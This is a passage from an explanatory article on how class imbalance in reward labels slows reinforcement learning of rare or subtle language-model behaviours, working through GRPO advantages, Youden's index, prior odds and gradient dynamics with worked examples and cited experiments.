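# How class imbalance in reward labels stalls reinforcement learning of rare or subtle behaviours

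## Reward labels, imbalance and the two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. When developers train a large language model this way, the model is the agent, each reply to a prompt is an attempt, and the reward is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a program can check the answer, the check determines whether the reply counts as a success. Otherwise, developers usually collect replies that people have labelled positive (the reply shows the wanted behaviour) or negative (it does not), and train a second model to predict the label.

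Labels are imbalanced when one is much more common than the other. Google's machine-learning course gives the example of card fraud, where fraudulent purchases might make up less than 0.1% of transactions. In reinforcement learning, the imbalance tends to be worst for the behaviours the agent most needs to learn, because an agent that rarely shows a behaviour produces few positive examples of it. The target behaviour is the one developers want the agent to learn. When it is rare, or hard to tell from its absence, training can run for thousands of steps without the agent learning anything.

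### From a reward to an update

A policy is the rule by which an agent acts. For a language model it is the probability π(reply | prompt) of each possible reply, and training changes those probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, θ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a round of training into four steps. The policy generates several replies to one prompt. A checking program or a reward model scores each reply. The training code compares the scores and turns each into an advantage, which is positive for a reply that did better than its companions and negative for one that did worse. Then comes the policy-gradient update:

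change in θ = step size × average over the replies of [advantage × ∇ log π(reply | prompt)]

The gradient term ∇ log π is the direction to move θ to make that reply more likely. A positive advantage moves θ in that direction, a negative one moves it the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves it unchanged. The update only raises or lowers the probability of replies the policy has already produced, and nothing in the formula describes a right answer.

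Methods differ in how they compute the advantage. The commonest choice for reasoning models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group of replies to the same prompt:

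advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one reply in a group of eight earns 1 and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the successful reply gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With four successes in eight, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A rare success therefore counts for more, but only if one appears in the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all the replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, however many of the replies were wrong. Some later variants change the formula. Dr. GRPO, for example, does not divide by the standard deviation, which reduces the extra weight on rare successes but does not remove it. A lone success in eight would get +0.875, and each of four successes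 in eight would get +0.5.

### True and learned rewards

A true reward comes from the correct label or outcome, such as whether the final number matches the answer key or the program passes its tests. A learned reward is the prediction of a model trained on labelled examples. If that model predicts whether an episode (one prompt with the agent's reply) is positive or negative, it is a reward classifier. *RLBFF* (2025) describes one, a language model trained to output only "Yes" or "No". Its reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No), which is 0 when the two are equally likely and about −3.9 when "Yes" has a probability of 2%.

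Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained the same models on the same task with both kinds of reward. The models answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Some runs used an answer key to accept or reject answers. Others used a language model as judge, which estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The judge was a general-purpose model not trained on labels for this task, but it filled the same role as a reward classifier. The training set had 750 questions. At a strict cut-off, one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on that judge's verdicts, then refused 98% of the held-out questions about former-state capitals that it had answered correctly before training. With the answer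 key as the reward, it refused only 2%, so a handful of wrong rewards was enough to make the model stop answering a small category of questions.

Calling a reward "true" is something of an idealisation. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish the reward a designer intends from the reward a checker outputs. They cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Using an answer key avoids the errors of a trained predictor, but a badly written checker introduces its own.

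### A running example: the hidden contradiction

A good assistant would tell users when their instructions conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests such as one for an email of exactly five sentences that later demanded at least ten. Given requests with one or two such conflicts, GPT-4o replied without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases. The best model tested, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, alerted the user in 45%. Newer models do little better when the conflict is less obvious. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tested 16 models on conversations in which a user's new wish clashes with an earlier one and the user shows no sign of noticing, such as when a late-night jazz show is added to a trip for a wife and children. On average, the models recognised the conflict in 19.8% of their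 replies, and the best model did so in 31.7%.

Suppose developers want to train this behaviour into an assistant. They collect 10,000 episodes, each a request containing a hidden contradiction together with the assistant's reply, and people label an episode positive if the reply points out the contradiction. In this invented example, 200 episodes are positive and 9,800 are negative, so the base rate, the share of positives among the labelled examples, is 2%. If the replies came from the current assistant, its success rate, the probability that any one attempt succeeds, is also 2%.

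### Why 98% accuracy can be worthless

A classifier that labels all 10,000 episodes "negative" is 98% accurate but finds none of the 200 replies that the developers care about. Training tends to push the classifier towards this behaviour because the negatives dominate the average error that it learns to reduce.

Other measures reveal the failure, and all are calculated from four counts: true positives (TP), false negatives (FN, positives the classifier missed), false positives (FP, negatives it labelled positive) and true negatives (TN).

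- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all examples
- True positive rate, TPR, also called recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR

J runs from 1 for a perfect classifier, through 0 for one that cannot tell the classes apart, to −1 for one that is always wrong. Here are three classifiers on the 10,000 episodes:

| Classifier | TP | FP | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Precision | J |
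|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| "Positive" at random, 2% of the time | 4 | 196 | 96.1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Imperfect but informative | 140 | 490 | 94.5% | 70% | 5% | 22% | 0.65 |

Ranking the classifiers by accuracy puts the only one that has learned anything about contradictions last. This happens because, compared with always answering "negative", a classifier gains one correct answer for each true positive and loses one for each false positive. Its accuracy is higher only if more than half of its positive calls are right, and at a base rate of 2% that requires a TPR more than 49 times the FPR.

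Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when John Finley, a US Army sergeant, began issuing tornado forecasts. According to the counts in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page on forecast verification, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. A critic observed that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Yet Finley's forecasts contained real information that their accuracy did not reflect. He correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms in the 2,752 cases without one, which gives a J of about 0.52.

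Unlike J, precision depends on the base rate. If half the episodes were positive, the informative classifier in the table would have a precision of 93% instead of 22% with the same TPR and FPR, while its J would stay at 0.65. J is therefore more useful for measuring a reward, since the share of positives among the agent's replies changes as the agent learns, although Rad and colleagues caution that TPR and FPR may drift during training too.

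All these figures depend on the cut-off chosen for the classifier's score. They are also noisy when there are few positives. If the developers set aside a tenth of the episodes for testing, they have about 20 positives for measuring TPR, so an estimate of 70% has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

### Rare and subtle

A behaviour is rare when few examples are positive, and subtle when the positives look much like the negatives. The two often occur together, but not always. If 200 of the 10,000 replies were in French, a classifier could easily learn to pick them out despite the 2% base rate. Pointing out a contradiction is subtler, because a reply that does so may differ by only half a sentence from one that ignores it.

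Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, treat the two as separate quantities: the ratio of negatives to positives, and the distance between the classes. In their model each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the distance is measured in standard deviations. (A third quantity, the number of examples per input feature, is set to one here.) Their formula gives the TPR of the classifier that makes the fewest errors overall:

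| Distance between the classes | TPR at a 50% base rate | TPR at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (obvious) | 98% | 85% |
| 2 | 84% | 17% |
| 1 (subtle) | 69% | under 0.1% |

Rarity alone lowers the classifier's TPR by 13 points when the classes are far apart. Subtlety alone lowers it by 29 points when the classes are equally common. Together they reduce it almost to zero, even though no available classifier is more accurate. Real replies do not follow neat normal distributions, so the exact figures matter less than how much worse detection gets when rarity and subtlety combine.

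The contradiction benchmarks offer a rough check on the effect of subtlety alone, because conflicts are common in both. He et al. asked models whether a request contained a conflict, using test sets that were about half positive. Claude-4.5-Sonnet reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 87.3%. Wang et al. first tested models on 100 conversations, 60 of which contained an unsignalled conflict. Models asked to classify these conversations found 25% of the conflicts on average and mostly mistook the rest for normal dialogue. The two studies used different models and scores, so the gap is not a clean measure of subtlety's effect, but a shortage of positives in the test set cannot explain the misses.

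### Where the imbalance acts

Imbalance can occur in three places: the labels used to train a reward classifier, the agent's own attempts, and the correct answers in a verdict task, where the agent outputs a yes-or-no judgement. Skewed training labels make the reward unreliable, because the classifier learns to output the common label whatever the agent does. If the agent's attempts are almost all failures, the reward is correct but there are hardly any successes to reinforce. In a verdict task with skewed answers, the reward is correct and successes are plentiful, but the agent can earn most of them by always giving the more common verdict.

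The running example can take all three forms. In the first, developers train a reward classifier on the 10,000 episodes. In the second, people judge each new reply correctly, but the assistant still succeeds only once in fifty attempts. In the third, developers show the agent the episodes and ask whether each reply pointed out the contradiction, and "no" is right 98% of the time. Replacing the classifier with a true reward helps only in the first case.

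The more common label depends on what people label. In PRM800K, a public dataset of mathematical solutions with a label on each step, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, since one bad step ruins a solution (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*). Training on these data therefore pushes a classifier of steps towards "correct" and a classifier of whole solutions towards "incorrect". Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency of many step-scoring models to this skew. Qwen-PRM-7B, for example, accepts 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones, a J of 0.26. GenPRM-7B has almost the same J but is stricter, accepting 52% of correct steps and 26% of incorrect ones, so label skew is probably not the only influence on which way a reward model errs.

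An imbalance between an agent's correct and incorrect attempts can also skew the labels used to train it to judge those attempts. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models both to solve mathematics problems and to judge whether their own solutions were correct. Wrong solutions outnumbered right ones, so if the solutions had not been filtered before judging, "wrong" would usually have been the correct verdict.

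## Why a classifier trained on skewed labels predicts the majority

When positives are rare, a classifier tends to predict the majority label for two separate reasons. First, many inputs that look somewhat positive are still more likely to be negative, so even a classifier that has learned everything it can from the data labels them negative. Second, most of the training examples are negative, so the classifier fits those first.

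### Prior odds and evidence

At a base rate of 2%, the odds that an episode is positive are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, before the classifier looks at the reply. These are the prior odds. The reply supplies evidence, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of such a reply among positives divided by its frequency among negatives. Suppose the reply contains the words "just to check", which are ten times as common in replies that point out a contradiction as in other replies. Prior odds of 1 to 49 then become posterior odds of 10 to 49, a probability of 17%, so "negative" is still the better guess. The classifier that makes the fewest errors predicts "positive" only when the posterior odds exceed 1, which here requires a likelihood ratio above 49. If the classes were equally common, a ratio above 1 would be enough.

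The figure of 49 assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) gives a more general threshold, the ratio of negatives to positives multiplied by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If missing a contradiction were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall back to 1. Ordinary training treats the two errors as equally bad because it gives every example the same weight.

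Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The logarithm of 1/49 is about −3.9, so the classifier's score is −3.9 plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The Yes-or-No reward classifier in *RLBFF* outputs this kind of score. If developers trained it on the 10,000 episodes, a reply with no evidence either way would score −3.9, and a reply would need 3.9 units of favourable evidence to reach zero. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes the same offset in networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In these networks, each class's score includes the logarithm of that class's share of the training labels.

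### How rarity and subtlety compound

Now suppose the classifier's only input is a number x for each reply, which might measure how strongly the reply questions the request. This number is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 among negatives and d among positives. A subtle behaviour has a small d, so the two distributions overlap heavily.

For these distributions the likelihood ratio at x is exp(dx − d²/2). Setting it equal to 49 and solving for x gives the point above which "positive" becomes the better guess:

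cut-off = d/2 + ln(49)/d

The term d/2 is the midpoint between the two means, which is the best cut-off when the classes are equally common, and ln(49)/d is how far the positives' rarity shifts it. *ImGCL* (2022), a paper on classifying the nodes of a network when some classes are rare, derives the same formula for any class proportions. The TPR is the share of the positives' bell curve that lies beyond the cut-off.

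| d | Cut-off | TPR | FPR | "Positive" calls expected in 10,000 episodes | Probability given to an average positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 0.035% | 0.0006% | 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 2.95 | 17% | 0.16% | 50 | 13% |
| 4 | 2.97 | 85% | 0.15% | 184 | 98% |

The TPRs match those that Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué's formula gave earlier. They drop steeply as the classes get closer because the cut-off shifts by ln(49) divided by d. When the classes are far apart, each step along x is strong evidence, and the cut-off has to move only one standard deviation for the evidence to reach 49 to 1. At d = 1, each step is weak evidence, and the cut-off has to move 3.9 standard deviations. Only one positive in about 2,900 then lies beyond it, so the best possible classifier would usually call all 10,000 episodes negative.

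At a base rate of 0.1%, the best classifier would find 61% of the positives at d = 4 but only 0.7% at d = 2.

The classifier at d = 1 has still learned something. It gives an average positive a probability of 3.3%, well above the base rate, and scores a random positive above a random negative 76% of the time. But very few inputs are more likely to be positive than negative, so a threshold of 50% turns nearly all the scores into negative labels and discards this information. Moving the threshold is therefore among the remedies in "Repairing the reward classifier".

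### Why training reaches the minority late

A real classifier may do worse than this ideal one. *Neural network classification and prior class probabilities* (Lawrence, Burns and colleagues, 1998) examines why neural networks struggled with rare classes even though, in theory, they approximate the correct posterior probabilities. The theory assumes a large enough network, unlimited data, training that finds the best possible solution, and the same class proportions in training as in use. Lawrence and colleagues often traced the problem to training, which in practice tends to stop at an inferior solution.

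Training on the 10,000 episodes goes wrong at the start, when the classifier typically gives every episode a probability near 50%. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes the classifier's score by the gap between the predicted probability and the label, so each positive pushes it up by 0.5 and each negative down by the same amount. The 200 positives push up by 100 in total, while the 9,800 negatives push down by 4,900. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to lower every episode's score equally until the two totals balance, which happens at a predicted probability of 2%.

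By that point the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.10, although the classifier still cannot tell one episode from another. The loss on the positives has risen from 0.69 to 3.9. Developers who watch only the average loss would think the classifier was learning quickly.

*An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets* (Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues, 1991) explains this pattern by splitting the gradient into one part from each class. It proves that in a network with one hidden layer and positive inputs, the two parts initially point more than 90 degrees apart, and that their expected lengths are roughly proportional to the number of examples in each class. Their sum therefore points in nearly the same direction as the majority's part, so a training step that reduces the majority's error increases the minority's.

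In those experiments, the error on the minority class then stayed high for thousands of iterations. Some of that delay came from the squared-error loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confidently wrong. Cross-entropy avoids this problem, so current classifiers should recover faster, but their first training step still increases the minority class's error.

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, extended the argument to other networks and later steps. They assume that each class's loss is smooth, meaning that neither the loss nor its gradient changes abruptly as the parameters move. Let α be the angle between the two class gradients, and let C be the length of the majority's gradient divided by the length of the minority's, g. One small step changes the minority's loss by approximately

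−step size × g² × (1 + C × cos α)

The minority's loss falls only if the last bracket is positive. When the two classes' gradients are the same size (C = 1), the bracket is positive at any angle between them below 180 degrees. But at the start of training, C is roughly the imbalance ratio. With seven negatives per positive, the angle must be below about 98 degrees, and with 49 it must be below 91.2, so almost any conflict between the gradients raises the minority's loss. As the classifier gets better at the majority, the majority's gradient shrinks, C falls, and the minority begins to influence the steps.

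Francazi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 30,000 images of animals as the majority class and 500 of vehicles as the minority. They trained a small network by full-batch gradient descent, in which every update uses all the data. Within the first epoch (one pass through the data), the network identified every animal correctly but no vehicles. They call this fall in the minority's true positive rate the minority initial drop.

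They then trained the same network but rescaled the two class gradients to equal length before each step, and the drop disappeared. Recall averaged over the two classes reached 70% on a balanced test set after 122 steps, compared with 2,200 for ordinary gradient descent. Both runs used the same images and labels, so a lack of information about vehicles cannot explain the delay.

With 5,000 trucks and 714 cars, a ratio of 7 to 1, ordinary gradient descent took 272 steps to reach the same mark. The delay was about eight times as long at 60 to 1 as at 7 to 1. That fits the paper's prediction that learning time grows in proportion to the imbalance, although two datasets with different images are weak evidence for a scaling law.

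Most training computes each update from a small random batch, which may contain few or no positives. At a base rate of 2%, a batch of 64 episodes contains 1.3 positives on average, and 27% of batches contain none. A gradient averaged over one or two examples has an erratic direction, which equalising its length does not fix. Francazi and colleagues found that the drop persisted in small batches even after they equalised the gradients, but disappeared when every batch held equal numbers of examples from both classes.

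Their analysis depends on the ratio between the gradients, and class sizes are only one influence on it. They suggest that a difference in difficulty between the classes could have the same effect, but they did not test this. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that separation between the classes matters. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, they trained networks on 30 imbalanced datasets. On most datasets, the true positive rate on the training data fell to zero in the early epochs, while the network classified at least 99% of negatives correctly within three epochs.

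A dataset of network attacks was an exception. It had 110 negatives per positive, but its classes were far apart and the network learned both at the same rate. The number of positives also seemed to matter. A mammography dataset with 42 negatives per positive did not show the drop, but a dataset of bacterial proteins with only seven positives did, even though its ratio was slightly lower and its classes were similarly separated.

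### Bias amplification by gradient descent

While the classifier still ignores the minority, it is close to the solution it would have reached without the minority. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, call this a stereotypical predictor. They study bias amplification, in which training turns an imbalance in the data into a larger one in the predictions.

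The total loss is L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ comes from the majority and L₀ from the minority. L₀ is assumed to have a small gradient and little curvature, both at most τ, and L₁ is assumed to curve by at least δ in every direction near its stationary points, where its gradient is zero. If τ is small enough relative to δ, each stationary point of L has a corresponding stationary point of L₁, which fits the majority alone, at most 4τ/δ away. Outside small regions around the stationary points of L₁, every gradient step on L also lowers L₁. Only inside those regions can a step lower L₀ while raising L₁.

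The curvature assumption is strong, because large networks usually have many directions in which the loss is almost flat. Bachoc and colleagues point out that a slight change to the loss, such as a small penalty on large parameters, removes perfectly flat directions. But a small penalty also makes δ small, so the result then covers only very small minorities.

In their experiments, the two solutions were close together even in a real network. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 11 million parameters, on photographs of trucks and cars, about 3% of which were cars. They first trained the network to a stereotypical predictor, then continued on the full data. It needed another 469 epochs on average to reach the solution that accounts for the cars, yet its parameters moved by only 0.6% of their overall size. Because the solutions are so close, the gradient between them is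 weak and progress is slow.

In a second experiment, they trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and removed most images from one of them. They compared the epochs needed for 90% training accuracy overall with the epochs needed for 90% on the reduced class:

| Images left in the reduced class (5,000 in each other class) | Extra epochs needed by ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 292% |
| 500 | 164% |
| 1,500 | 113% |
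| 4,000 | 0% |

With 50 images, accuracy on the reduced class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. At this level, the seven network designs needed 145% to 450% extra training, and the two largest needed the least.

A classifier can also neglect a small subgroup within a class. In a dataset of US adults labelled by income, Bachoc and colleagues treated high-income women, 3% of the training set, as the minority, and a network needed 416% more training to reach 90% on them. A reward classifier could have the same problem among its positive examples. If most of the 200 positive replies point out clashing numbers and only a handful point out clashing dates, the classifier may learn to recognise the first kind long before the second, and its overall TPR would not show the gap.

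How fast the delay grows with imbalance is unsettled. Francazi and colleagues expect it to grow in proportion to the imbalance. Bachoc and colleagues derive a lower bound on the time to reach the stereotypical predictor, and that bound grows only logarithmically. In their simplest example, shrinking the minority's weight from one hundredth to one ten-thousandth raises the number of steps from about 525 to 990. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) find that a simplified network takes √R times as long to tell two rare classes apart as to tell two common ones apart, where R is the ratio of a common class's size to a rare one's. That comparison needs at least four classes, so it does not apply directly to a reward classifier, which has two. These results are for different events in different models, and developers cannot work out from any of them how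 long to train.

The delay also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent takes small steps when the gradient is small. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each parameter's step so that weak gradients still produce sizeable changes. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) bounds the time until a step can favour some minority over the majority, using idealised versions of both methods. Halving the minority's weight quadruples the bound for gradient descent but only doubles it for the Adam-like method.

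An upper bound does not prove that Adam is faster on every problem. In linear regressions on two real datasets, the advantage of Adam's idealised counterpart grew as the minority shrank, at close to the predicted rate on one dataset and much more slowly on the other. The difference was clearer in a small language model trained from scratch on Wikipedia text. Its loss on the rarest 5% of tokens (the word fragments it predicts) rose throughout training with gradient descent, but with AdamW, a common version of Adam, it rose at first and then fell.

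AdamW did not remove the lag in the earlier image experiments. With 50 images in the reduced class, ResNet-18 needed 465% more training to learn it under AdamW, compared with 292% under gradient descent. But AdamW often reached the overall target sooner, so a larger percentage delay does not necessarily mean more training in total.

### What longer training can and cannot cure

The one-feature example with d = 2 shows both causes. Suppose the classifier's score is wx + b and training starts with w and b at zero. The best values are w = 2 and b = −5.9, of which −3.9 comes from the prior odds. At the first step, the gradient pushes b down 24 times as strongly as it pushes w up, so the score falls for every episode and the classifier predicts "negative" for all of them. As training continues, w grows and the classifier starts to label the clearest positives correctly. Its TPR approaches 17%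 but goes no higher, because the classifier is then making as few errors as possible. Longer training overcomes the slow start but leaves the other 83% of positives below the cut-off.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the temporary part of the problem, a delay in learning rare classes, when they trained a small image network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with ten. Ordinary training separated the two common classes by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. When they gave the rare classes more weight in the loss, the network learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, both kinds of training reach the same solution, and the weighting changes only how soon they reach it.

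Large networks can continue past the ideal classifier and memorise their training examples. In the experiments by Mustapha and colleagues, the TPR on the training data eventually climbed from zero to 100%, but on new data it generally stayed below the share of negatives classified correctly, with the widest gaps on the most imbalanced datasets. Bachoc and colleagues also found a gap between training and test performance in the income data when they used XGBoost, which adds decision trees one after another. As they added trees, training accuracy on high-income women rose from 55% to 85%. Test accuracy on the same group rose from 53% at the first checkpoint to 60% at the second, and then stayed there.

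Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why memorisation helps so little. They use the same two bell-shaped classes as above but give each example thousands of features. With so many features, a linear classifier can find some combination that puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary and at least a minimum distance from it. Fitting the classifier pushes training examples that would have fallen short up to exactly that distance, but it doesn't do the same for new examples.

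In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and 15% positives, more than half of the positives had needed it, a much larger share than among the negatives. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in a training set of 6,377 film reviews, 2% of them negative, represented by 768 features from BERT, an early language model. Of these experiments, this one is closest to training a reward classifier, which usually starts from a pretrained language model. Most of the others trained image or tabular classifiers from scratch, so reward classifiers may not show delays of the same length.

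Developers can tell these situations apart by tracking the classifier's scores separately for training positives, held-out positives and negatives. If all three groups score about 2%, the classifier has not yet learned to distinguish positives from negatives, and more training may help if the replies contain enough information to separate them. If held-out positives consistently score above the negatives but seldom reach 50%, and the held-out loss has stopped falling, the prior odds are the likely cause, and further training can raise the TPR only by overfitting. If nearly all training positives score above 50% but most held-out positives do not, the classifier has memorised its 200 positives, and extra epochs will not help until it has more positives or a different way of fitting them.

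## How a majority-predicting reward classifier stalls the agent

Developers usually freeze a reward classifier after training it, then use it to score the agent's replies. The agent learns only from differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. If the classifier always predicts the majority class and outputs hard labels, every reply gets the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. If developers use the classifier's probabilities instead, the rewards still differ, but the differences may be too small to outweigh other influences on training.

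### Hard labels

Suppose the developers of the contradiction-spotting assistant use the best possible classifier for the subtle case, d = 1, and give a reward of 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The assistant succeeds in 2% of its attempts. The classifier accepts 0.035% of the successes and 0.0006% of the failures, so about 12 replies in a million receive a reward of 1, and only one in 10,000 groups of eight contains such a reply. In every other group, all the rewards are 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change, even if one of the eight replies pointed out the contradiction.

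Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the update from one group with yes-or-no rewards:

GRPO update = σ × (average ∇ log π of accepted replies − average ∇ log π of rejected replies)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G when the checker accepts k of G replies. In a group of eight it is 0.5 for four acceptances, 0.33 for one, and 0 for none or all eight. The algebra uses only the rewards, so it holds whether or not the checker is right. A classifier that always answers "positive" or always answers "negative" therefore makes the update zero, which stalls the agent whatever the step size.

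DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose samples all receive the same reward and samples more groups. With this classifier, it would have to sample about 10,000 groups to find a usable one. With a true reward, 15% of groups would be usable. "When the reward is true but success is rare" discusses why the rest would not be.

A strict pass mark can produce the same pattern of rewards. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a pass/fail reward that only 21 of 6,000 answers earned. Some failing answers met most of the grading criteria, scoring as high as 0.92 out of 1. The answers came in groups of six, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups had no passing answers and gave no signal.

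### The advantage gap is J divided by σ

Most classifiers are neither perfect nor constant. Rad and colleagues work out how fast an agent learns from one in between. Let s be the agent's success rate on a prompt. The classifier accepts a share q of all replies:

q = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

The average reward is then q, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward with that average is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A good reply earns TPR on average and a bad one earns FPR. Subtracting the mean and dividing by σ gives their expected advantages:

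- good reply: (TPR − q)/σ = (1 − s) × J/σ
- bad reply: (FPR − q)/σ = −s × J/σ

The gap between them is J/σ, where J is Youden's index, TPR − FPR. For small steps, and a policy that chooses between one good and one bad kind of reply, this leads to

change in s per step = step size × (J/σ) × [s(1 − s)]²

One factor of s(1 − s) comes from sampling, because an update can favour one kind of reply only if the group contains both. The other comes from converting log-odds to probabilities, because the same change in log-odds changes a probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1. Both factors also apply to a true reward, and "Choosing between a learned and a true reward" derives their effect on learning time.

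Everything else in the formula is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. The success rate climbs towards 100% if J is positive, falls towards zero if J is negative, and does not move systematically if J is 0. The majority default has a TPR and an FPR of 0, so its J is 0.

Dividing by σ seems to help a classifier that rarely accepts anything, because its σ is tiny. At d = 1, J is 0.00034 and σ is 0.0035, which gives a gap of 0.097. A true reward would give 7.1, about 74 times as much. But the formula assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, a lone accepted reply gets an advantage of 2.65 however rare acceptance is, so the gap cannot exceed about 2.65 × J when acceptances are rare. These are the exact gaps for groups of eight at a success rate of 2%:

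| Reward | J | Groups with mixed rewards | Expected advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 15% | 2.57 |
| Informative classifier (TPR 70%, FPR 5%) | 0.65 | 41% | 1.58 |
| Best classifier at d = 2 | 0.17 | 4% | 0.45 |
| Best classifier at d = 1 | 0.00034 | 0.01% | 0.0009 |
| Always "negative" | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 99% | 0 |

The gap is now close to proportional to J. Compared with an agent trained on the true reward, an agent would learn at about 61% of the speed with the informative classifier, 17% with the classifier at d = 2, and about 1/2,900 with the classifier at d = 1. In theory the last agent still learns, because J is positive, but too slowly to detect within any training budget.

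The last two rows have the same J but would look different in training. The always-negative classifier freezes the policy. Coin flips produce a large advantage in almost every group, but these advantages are unrelated to which replies are good, so the policy wanders. A developer who checks only whether the parameters are changing would notice the frozen policy but miss the wandering one.

A nearly constant classifier may also have a negative J. Suppose it accepts none of 20 held-out positives and 3 of 980 held-out negatives. The measured J is −0.003, but with so few positives the true TPR could be as high as 14%. The developers could not tell from this test whether the reward would improve the agent, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

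### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the three regimes by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems, groups of eight, and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Unit tests gave the correct verdict on each program, and the researchers flipped verdicts at random to produce a chosen TPR and FPR. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured first-attempt accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model scored about 12.8%.

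| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The gains are roughly proportional to J and change direction where the group-of-eight calculation predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 may be partly due to long answers. The training software gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit, which may have lowered the effective J further.

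The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because false positives raise σ more than false negatives do when successes are scarce. At a success rate of 12.8% in groups of eight, the advantage gap is about 25% larger in the setting without false positives. So when successes are scarce, a classifier that errs towards the common verdict, "no", does less damage than one with the same J that errs towards "yes", as long as it accepts enough replies to produce mixed groups.

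Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise with a positive J slows learning but does not change where it ends. The experiment supports the claim that noise slows learning, but the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so it cannot show whether they would have reached the same endpoint.

The J = 0 runs used coin-flip rewards, so they did not test an always-negative classifier. Random rewards have sometimes improved a model's scores. Gupta and Joshi discuss a study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The proposed explanations include that GRPO's limit on the size of each update amplifies habits the model already has, and that the model had seen the benchmark during its earlier training.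 Neither effect could help an agent whose classifier always answers "negative", because every advantage is then zero and the reward produces no update.

### A penalty can make the loss permanent

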